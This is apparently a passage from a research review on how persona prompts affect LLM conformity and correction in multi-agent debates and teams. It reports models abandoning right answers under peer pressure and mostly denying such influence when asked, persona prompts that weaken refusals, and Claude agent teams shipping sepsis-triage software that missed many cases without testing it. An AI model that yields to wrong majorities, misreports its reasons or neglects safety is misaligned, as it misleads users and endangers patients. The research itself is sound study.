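The evidence favors treating the model with no assigned persona as a character, though one in an unusual position. Assigned roles range gradually from ghosts, which are unlike this default assistant, through bartenders to consultants, which resemble it, and base models already contain much of what makes it distinctive. Refusals also fail under harmful personas, which is evidence against the view that the assistant's dispositions persist in every role. Personas do share features with the assistant, which suggests that some of its habits carry over, at least in small models. The two views are partly compatible, because a character can keep some habits while playing someone else, as an actor keeps the same voice.

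The immersive mode is the best reason to think that the default differs in kind from assigned personas, but the results for individual personas make it look less like a simple switch. One of its two features was active in over 97 percent of answers by the janitor, the robot and the dog, compared with 45 percent of the English teacher's and 4 percent of the assistant's. The teacher's style was also the closest to the assistant's. The difference could be one of degree, even if most personas are far enough from the assistant to look like a separate group.

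Models with no assigned persona do not consistently yield more or less than models with one. Adding a persona made Gemini less insistent, but it made most of the models in Shah and colleagues' study less sycophantic. Comparing each persona with a neutral one, such as a name with no description, would let experimenters separate the effect of a trait from the effect of replacing the default assistant.

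To test whether the default model falls on a continuum with assigned characters or differs from them in kind, researchers could choose about 30 roles that vary in how closely they resemble the assistant. They could then ask the model the same Asch questions in each role, alone and with peers. Suppose peer pressure changed 40 percent of the model's answers as a ghost, 25 percent as a bartender and 15 percent as a consultant. A rate of 13 percent with no persona would continue the trend, while 3 or 50 percent would be a jump from even the most similar roles. Researchers could also include the prompt "You are a helpful AI assistant." On either account, the model should behave the same with this prompt as with no persona, so any difference would show how much the mere presence of a system prompt matters.

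Researchers could also change a persona's position directly. Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis and raises activations to that minimum whenever they fall below it. It cut harmful answers to their persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without reducing scores on tests of ability. Using it on an agreeable and a disagreeable persona during an Asch or Milgram experiment would keep both near the assistant. If both then yielded as often as the model with no assigned persona, their distance from the assistant would explain why they had yielded more or less often before. If they still differed from each other, their traits would have an effect separate from that distance.

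## Do independent or skeptical personas stop models from giving way in groups?

When several models work together, a mistake by a few of them can spread to the rest. The easiest remedy is a persona prompt telling a model to think independently or to be skeptical of the others. In Bose's experiments, a one-sentence disagreeable persona removed conformity. But an agent that never yields also rejects good corrections, which are much of the reason to use a group. A useful persona would make an agent keep a right answer when the majority is wrong but give up a wrong one when the majority is right.

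### Two rates instead of one

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures these two abilities separately. In its debates, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The harmful conformity rate is how often an outnumbered agent switches from the right answer to the majority's wrong one in the next round. The beneficial correction rate is how often an outnumbered agent switches from a wrong answer to the majority's right one.

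Suppose an agent disagrees with the majority on R questions where the agent is right and on W questions where the majority is right. If h is the harmful conformity rate and b the beneficial correction rate, the agent ends up with this many right answers on those questions, ignoring switches to some third answer:

R × (1 − h) + W × b

In the invented example below, R is 100 and W is 200, because a majority is usually right more often than a single agent that disagrees with it.

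| Persona | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction | Right answers afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 60 + 140 = 200 |
| Independent | 10% | 55% | 90 + 110 = 200 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 25% | 90 + 50 = 140 |

The independent and stubborn personas both cut harmful conformity to a quarter of its original level. However, the independent persona leaves accuracy unchanged, and the agent gives 60 fewer correct answers with the stubborn one.

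Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared debate methods on competition mathematics using Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. In ordinary debate, where every agent reads all the others, harmful conformity was 51.4 percent, beneficial correction 73.9 percent and final accuracy 76.3 percent. CortexDebate, which uses the agents' confidence to decide which others each agent reads, reduced harmful conformity to 23.3 percent, but it also reduced beneficial correction to 59.6 percent and accuracy to 69.3 percent. Accuracy also depends on how good the agents' first answers are, so the two rates can't explain all of the drop in accuracy.

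### BenchForm and its independent thinker

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested an independent persona on BenchForm, their benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. One model answers after six scripted peers, who all agree. The benchmark has five versions:

1. **Raw:** the model answers alone.
2. **Correct Guidance:** the peers give the right answer.
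3. **Wrong Guidance:** the peers give the same wrong answer.
4. **Trust:** the peers answer five earlier questions correctly, then get the current one wrong.
5. **Doubt:** the peers answer five earlier questions wrongly, then get the current one right.

For most versions, the conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong with peers. For Correct Guidance, it is the share the model got wrong alone but right with peers, so it resembles the beneficial correction rate. These are the results for some of the models, all since superseded:

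| Model | Accepted a right answer (Correct Guidance) | Lost a right answer (Wrong Guidance) | Lost a right answer (Trust) | Lost a right answer (Doubt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.5% | 95.1% | 78.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 83.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 57.6% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
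| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |

Models that resisted wrong peers mostly resisted right ones too. Llama 3.1 70B often reacted against the group, which makes it look the most independent if we consider only Wrong Guidance, the condition where peers give wrong answers. Alone, it answered 64.1 percent of questions correctly. That fell to 45.4 percent when all six peers gave the right answer and rose to 73.7 percent when they all gave a wrong one.

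The Doubt column measures movement away from the peers rather than yielding to them, although Weng and colleagues call it conformity. The peers have the right answer by the time the model answers, so a model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one is moving away from them. Hao and colleagues' control for the effect of simply reconsidering suggests that some changes in every column would have happened without peers.

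Weng and colleagues varied the size of the majority by having some of the six peers disagree with it. In the Trust version, GPT-4o lost 37.9 percent of its right answers against six wrong peers and 17.3 percent against three. But a single dissenter made two models yield more, raising the rate from about 30 to 40 percent in Qwen2 72B and from 15.3 to 29.7 percent in Llama 3.1 405B. The design may explain this, because the dissenter gave the right answer but was the only peer who had got the earlier questions wrong, whereas Asch's allies had no record of earlier mistakes.

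To make models more independent, Weng and colleagues replaced the usual prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with a description of a thoughtful, independent thinker who checks other people's answers against its own knowledge. Of the three versions they tried, one told the model to "resist the pressure to conform", but the one they chose told it to be open to agreeing when others were correct. They also tried an alternative without a persona, a reflection step that asked the model to re-evaluate its answer before giving a final one.

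They summarized the results with an independence rate, the share of questions the model got right alone that it also got right in both the Trust and Doubt versions:

| Model | Usual prompt | Independent persona | Reflection step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | Little change |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.1% | 64.5% | Higher |
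| Llama 3 70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |

The persona helped all five models by this measure, but the measure includes only questions the model could already answer. A model that always ignored its peers would score close to 100 percent, even though it would never accept a correction.

The persona appears to have made the model less likely to correct its mistakes when its peers were right. With the persona, Llama 3.1 405B adopted its peers' right answer on 13.2 percent of the questions it had got wrong alone, down from 29.0 percent without it. By itself, that change would mean about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions when the peers were right. Weng and colleagues list the lower adoption rate among the persona's benefits because they count any move toward the group as conformity.

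Reflection often worked better than the persona, but less consistently. In the Trust version, reflection reduced GPT-4o's losses from 37.9 to 11.0 percent, while the persona reduced them to 23.8 percent. For Qwen2 72B, reflection raised them from 30.5 to 45.0 percent, because the model often switched to the majority's answer when given a second chance.

Asking a model whether others influenced it does not reliably detect conformity. When Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers already counted as conformity, Llama 3 70B's replies acknowledged influence in 160 of 254 cases and GPT-4o's in only 17 of 258.

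### What newer models change

The newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested followed peers toward plausible alternatives but not toward words with a very different meaning. An independent persona can therefore make the most difference on questions where the model is unsure. Other agents' answers are also most useful as evidence on those questions, so a general instruction to resist them could easily do harm.

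It also matters which agent gets the persona. In Xu and colleagues' debates, making the strongest agent disagreeable gave it more influence but raised the group's accuracy only slightly. That agent was usually the one worth listening to, whereas a weaker agent with the same persona would more often defend a mistake.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

A group may never agree if every agent is stubborn, or may agree too soon if all of them are compliant. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested mixtures of the two. They wrote eight persona prompts. The first describes a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. The eighth describes a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents, even if that means disregarding the facts.

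Two agents debated questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, for five rounds. The researchers tried every pairing of the eight personas, which also meant trying both assignments when the two agents ran on different models. The table shows accuracy without a judge, except in the last column, where a third agent without a persona read the debate and chose one of the two answers:

| Debaters | Worst personas | No personas | Best personas | No personas, with a judge |
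|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3 32B | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% | 86.65% |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% | 86.49% |

A single Qwen3 agent scored 85.50 percent, higher than these debates did even with the best personas. For the two Qwen agents, the best pairing got only three more questions right out of 1,221 than the agents without personas. Yao and colleagues picked that pairing as the best of many, so chance could easily account for the gain.

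The two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. Such a mixture did best in a debate among one Llama and two Qwen agents, but two troublemakers did best in the two-agent debates between Qwen and Llama. So the evidence against making every agent agreeable is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture. Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, where the best and worst persona pairings for Llama and Qwen were 5.9 points apart.

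Adding a judge helped the two-agent groups far more than choosing the best personas did, partly because two agents can't settle a disagreement by voting. With three Qwen debaters, which can settle one that way, a judge raised accuracy by only half a point. The judge's own persona made little difference, even when its prompt told it to please the debaters.

Agents echoed one another more as the debates went on, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

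### Telling an agent how open-minded to be

A prompt can also state directly how open-minded an agent is. Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a "belief box", a written list of beliefs with a strength from 1 to 5 for each, along with one of five levels of open-mindedness. They describe how an argument should change a belief with this equation:

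v′ = v + λa

Here v is the belief's old strength, v′ its new strength, a the force and direction of the argument, and λ (lambda) the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. For example, an argument with a force of −3 would lower a belief from 5 to 2 if λ is 1, but only to 4.4 if λ is 0.2. The program has the model judge how strong the belief should be after reading the debate, rather than calculating v′ from these values.

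Lowering open-mindedness alone is a poor way to reduce conformity. In the equation, open-mindedness (lambda) multiplies every argument equally, so a lower value makes agents more likely to keep false beliefs as well as true ones. Consistent with this, when agents read an argument against their belief in 46 ethical cases, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini changed their minds more often if their stated open-mindedness was higher. This happened whether the argument supported the side that had won an earlier debate about the case or the side that had lost it.

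Bilgin and colleagues then gave an agent the correct answer to an exam question and had it debate peers who all defended the same wrong answer. Everyone had the highest level of open-mindedness. Three peers changed the agent's belief slightly less often than one did:

| Model | One wrong peer | Three wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% |

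Larger groups influenced Phi-4 more in the ethical cases, where the rate rose from 35 percent with one peer to 47 percent with four. But Llama's rate fell from 15 to 8 percent, and GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its belief. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that peer pressure depends on group size. Size did make a difference, but more peers did not always mean more pressure.

Even with the most open-minded persona, most agents kept the right answer. This may be partly because the prompt gave them that answer as a belief held at maximum strength. The researchers did not run the exam questions with a wrong agent and correct peers, so we can't tell whether the same agents would have accepted a correction.

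### Slower agreement, similar accuracy

Personas can change how a group reaches agreement without making its answers more accurate. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents decide which of eight categories, such as greeting or encouragement, applied to each of 579 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring. If the pair couldn't agree, a third agent decided.

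Each agent was given a balanced, bold or empathetic persona. In four of six open-weight models, pairs with different personas agreed immediately less often than pairs with the same persona. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the odds of immediate agreement fell by almost half. But different personas had no significant effect on how often the final labels matched those of human experts.

Discussion did little to improve agreement with the human labels. With DeepSeek-R1 32B, the teams matched the labels in 90.0 percent of decisions and a single agent in 89.9 percent. With Llama 3.2 3B, the teams matched them in 81.6 percent and a single agent in 85.5 percent. Borchers and colleagues also made 432 finer comparisons between teams and single agents. Seventy showed a significant difference, and the single agent did better in 65 of those.

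But their measure of accuracy has a weakness. Most categories were rare, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched the human labels in about 92 percent of decisions, more than any of the models did. A persona could have changed how well agents recognized the rare categories without changing overall accuracy much. Also, none of the personas described a skeptic, and the bold one was assertive but willing to discuss its choices.

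### Controlling who reads whom

A program can keep agents from reading the majority's responses, rather than tell them to resist the majority. Wu and colleagues' method, DEAR, does this without changing the debating models. After each round, it measures how similar the agents' answers and reasoning are. One small controller then decides which other agents' responses each agent will read, and another sets how random that agent's next answer will be. The researchers trained both controllers by rewarding correct final answers.

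Three copies of Qwen3 8B debated for up to three rounds:

| Questions | Method | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Ordinary debate | 43.3% | 65.2% | 93.5% |
| School mathematics | DEAR | 12.5% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Ordinary debate | 51.4% | 73.9% | 76.3% |
| Competition mathematics | DEAR | 18.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
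| School science | Ordinary debate | 22.5% | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| School science | DEAR | 14.2% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Common misconceptions | Ordinary debate | 41.7% | 79.3% | 68.8% |
| Common misconceptions | DEAR | 18.3% | 86.7% | 80.8% |

Wu and colleagues' method produced less harmful conformity and more beneficial correction on every set of questions, which is the combination we want. Both methods used the same personas, so the personas can't explain the improvement. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, accuracy fell most when agents could no longer choose whom to read, and less when the personas were removed.

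One published debate shows how this can work. Three agents had to count the loops in a quantum physics diagram. One correctly answered three, and the other two answered six. For one round, the controller kept the correct agent from reading the others but let them read its answer. One of them checked the calculation and found its own mistake, and the other switched to three a round later. Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often a lone agent prevails.

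They also tested whether agents benefit more from different personas or from running on different models. These are the accuracies for ordinary debate on 100 questions of each kind:

| Group | Graduate-level science | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 21% |
| The same, with different personas | 76% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 37% |
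| The same three models, with different personas | 83% | 40% |

A difference of two or three questions could be chance. The gain from combining models is larger, though some of it may come from adding a model that is better at these questions. The personas described styles of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, so this comparison provides little evidence about personas written to be independent.

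Using several personas on one model might add little to a group's accuracy because the agents may make the same mistakes. If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 percent when they always make the same mistakes. Making the agents more stubborn can preserve their initial differences, but it can't give them knowledge that all three lack.

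DEAR needs training questions with known answers, and it works less well on material unlike those questions. With GPT-4o-mini, controllers trained on mathematics scored 76.0 percent on the questions about common misconceptions, compared with 83.5 percent for controllers trained on other question-answering tasks and 72.0 percent for ordinary debate.

### Making one agent responsible

Groups can also fail when nobody pressures anyone, because each agent leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Each agent or team built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was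 impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

The teams usually gave up more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models.

For personas, the most relevant comparison is between making every agent responsible for safety and giving one agent the job. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap between teams and a single agent. Having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code, worked on three models and unevenly on the other two. Only combining a lead with a safety document written by the manager reliably closed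 the gap. Peer review didn't close it, even when the reviewers' prompts focused on safety, and a group chat closed only part of it in some models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, the catch rate was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the gap fell to 4 points once a regression accounted for those three behaviors. The safety document worked differently, probably by making the agents more cautious, since it barely changed how often they tested the software.

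The regression may overstate how much the three behaviors explain. Another Claude model identified the behaviors from transcripts and was given each run's result in advance, although it had to quote evidence for every judgment. In a second task, recommending news articles, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

The experiment measured safety rather than conformity, since no majority was pressing an agent to accept a wrong answer. A safety lead is partly a persona, because a prompt describes the role, but the role also gives one agent alone authority over the whole product. An independent persona gives an agent neither the duty to check the others' work nor the power to correct it.

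### When a persona is enough

A persona may be enough when an agent has good reason to trust its own answer but gives it up too easily. The clearest case is the strongest member of a group. Another is an agent that reviews other people's opinions. In Xie and colleagues' simulated conference, for example, the senior agent followed vague majorities less often when told to decide independently. The prompt should describe how to check an answer and when to change it, because telling an agent only to resist will also block good corrections.

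Changing the group makes more sense than assigning personas in three situations. If the agents share the same mistakes, the group needs different models. If a correct minority is reading too many wrong answers, the system needs to control which agents read each other's answers. If no one is responsible for checking the final result, a specific person or agent needs that job. The evidence for these changes is stronger than the evidence for personas, but it comes from different tasks, so we can't tell which approach would work better on the same task.

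A direct comparison would give the same questions to groups of agents with and without an independent persona. Within each kind of group, agents would read answers from either all their peers or only selected ones. As a baseline, each agent would also reconsider its answer once without seeing any others. If the persona reduced switches from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right equally, it would only have made the agents stubborn. The agents would have become better at telling good answers from bad ones if only the switches from right to wrong fell.
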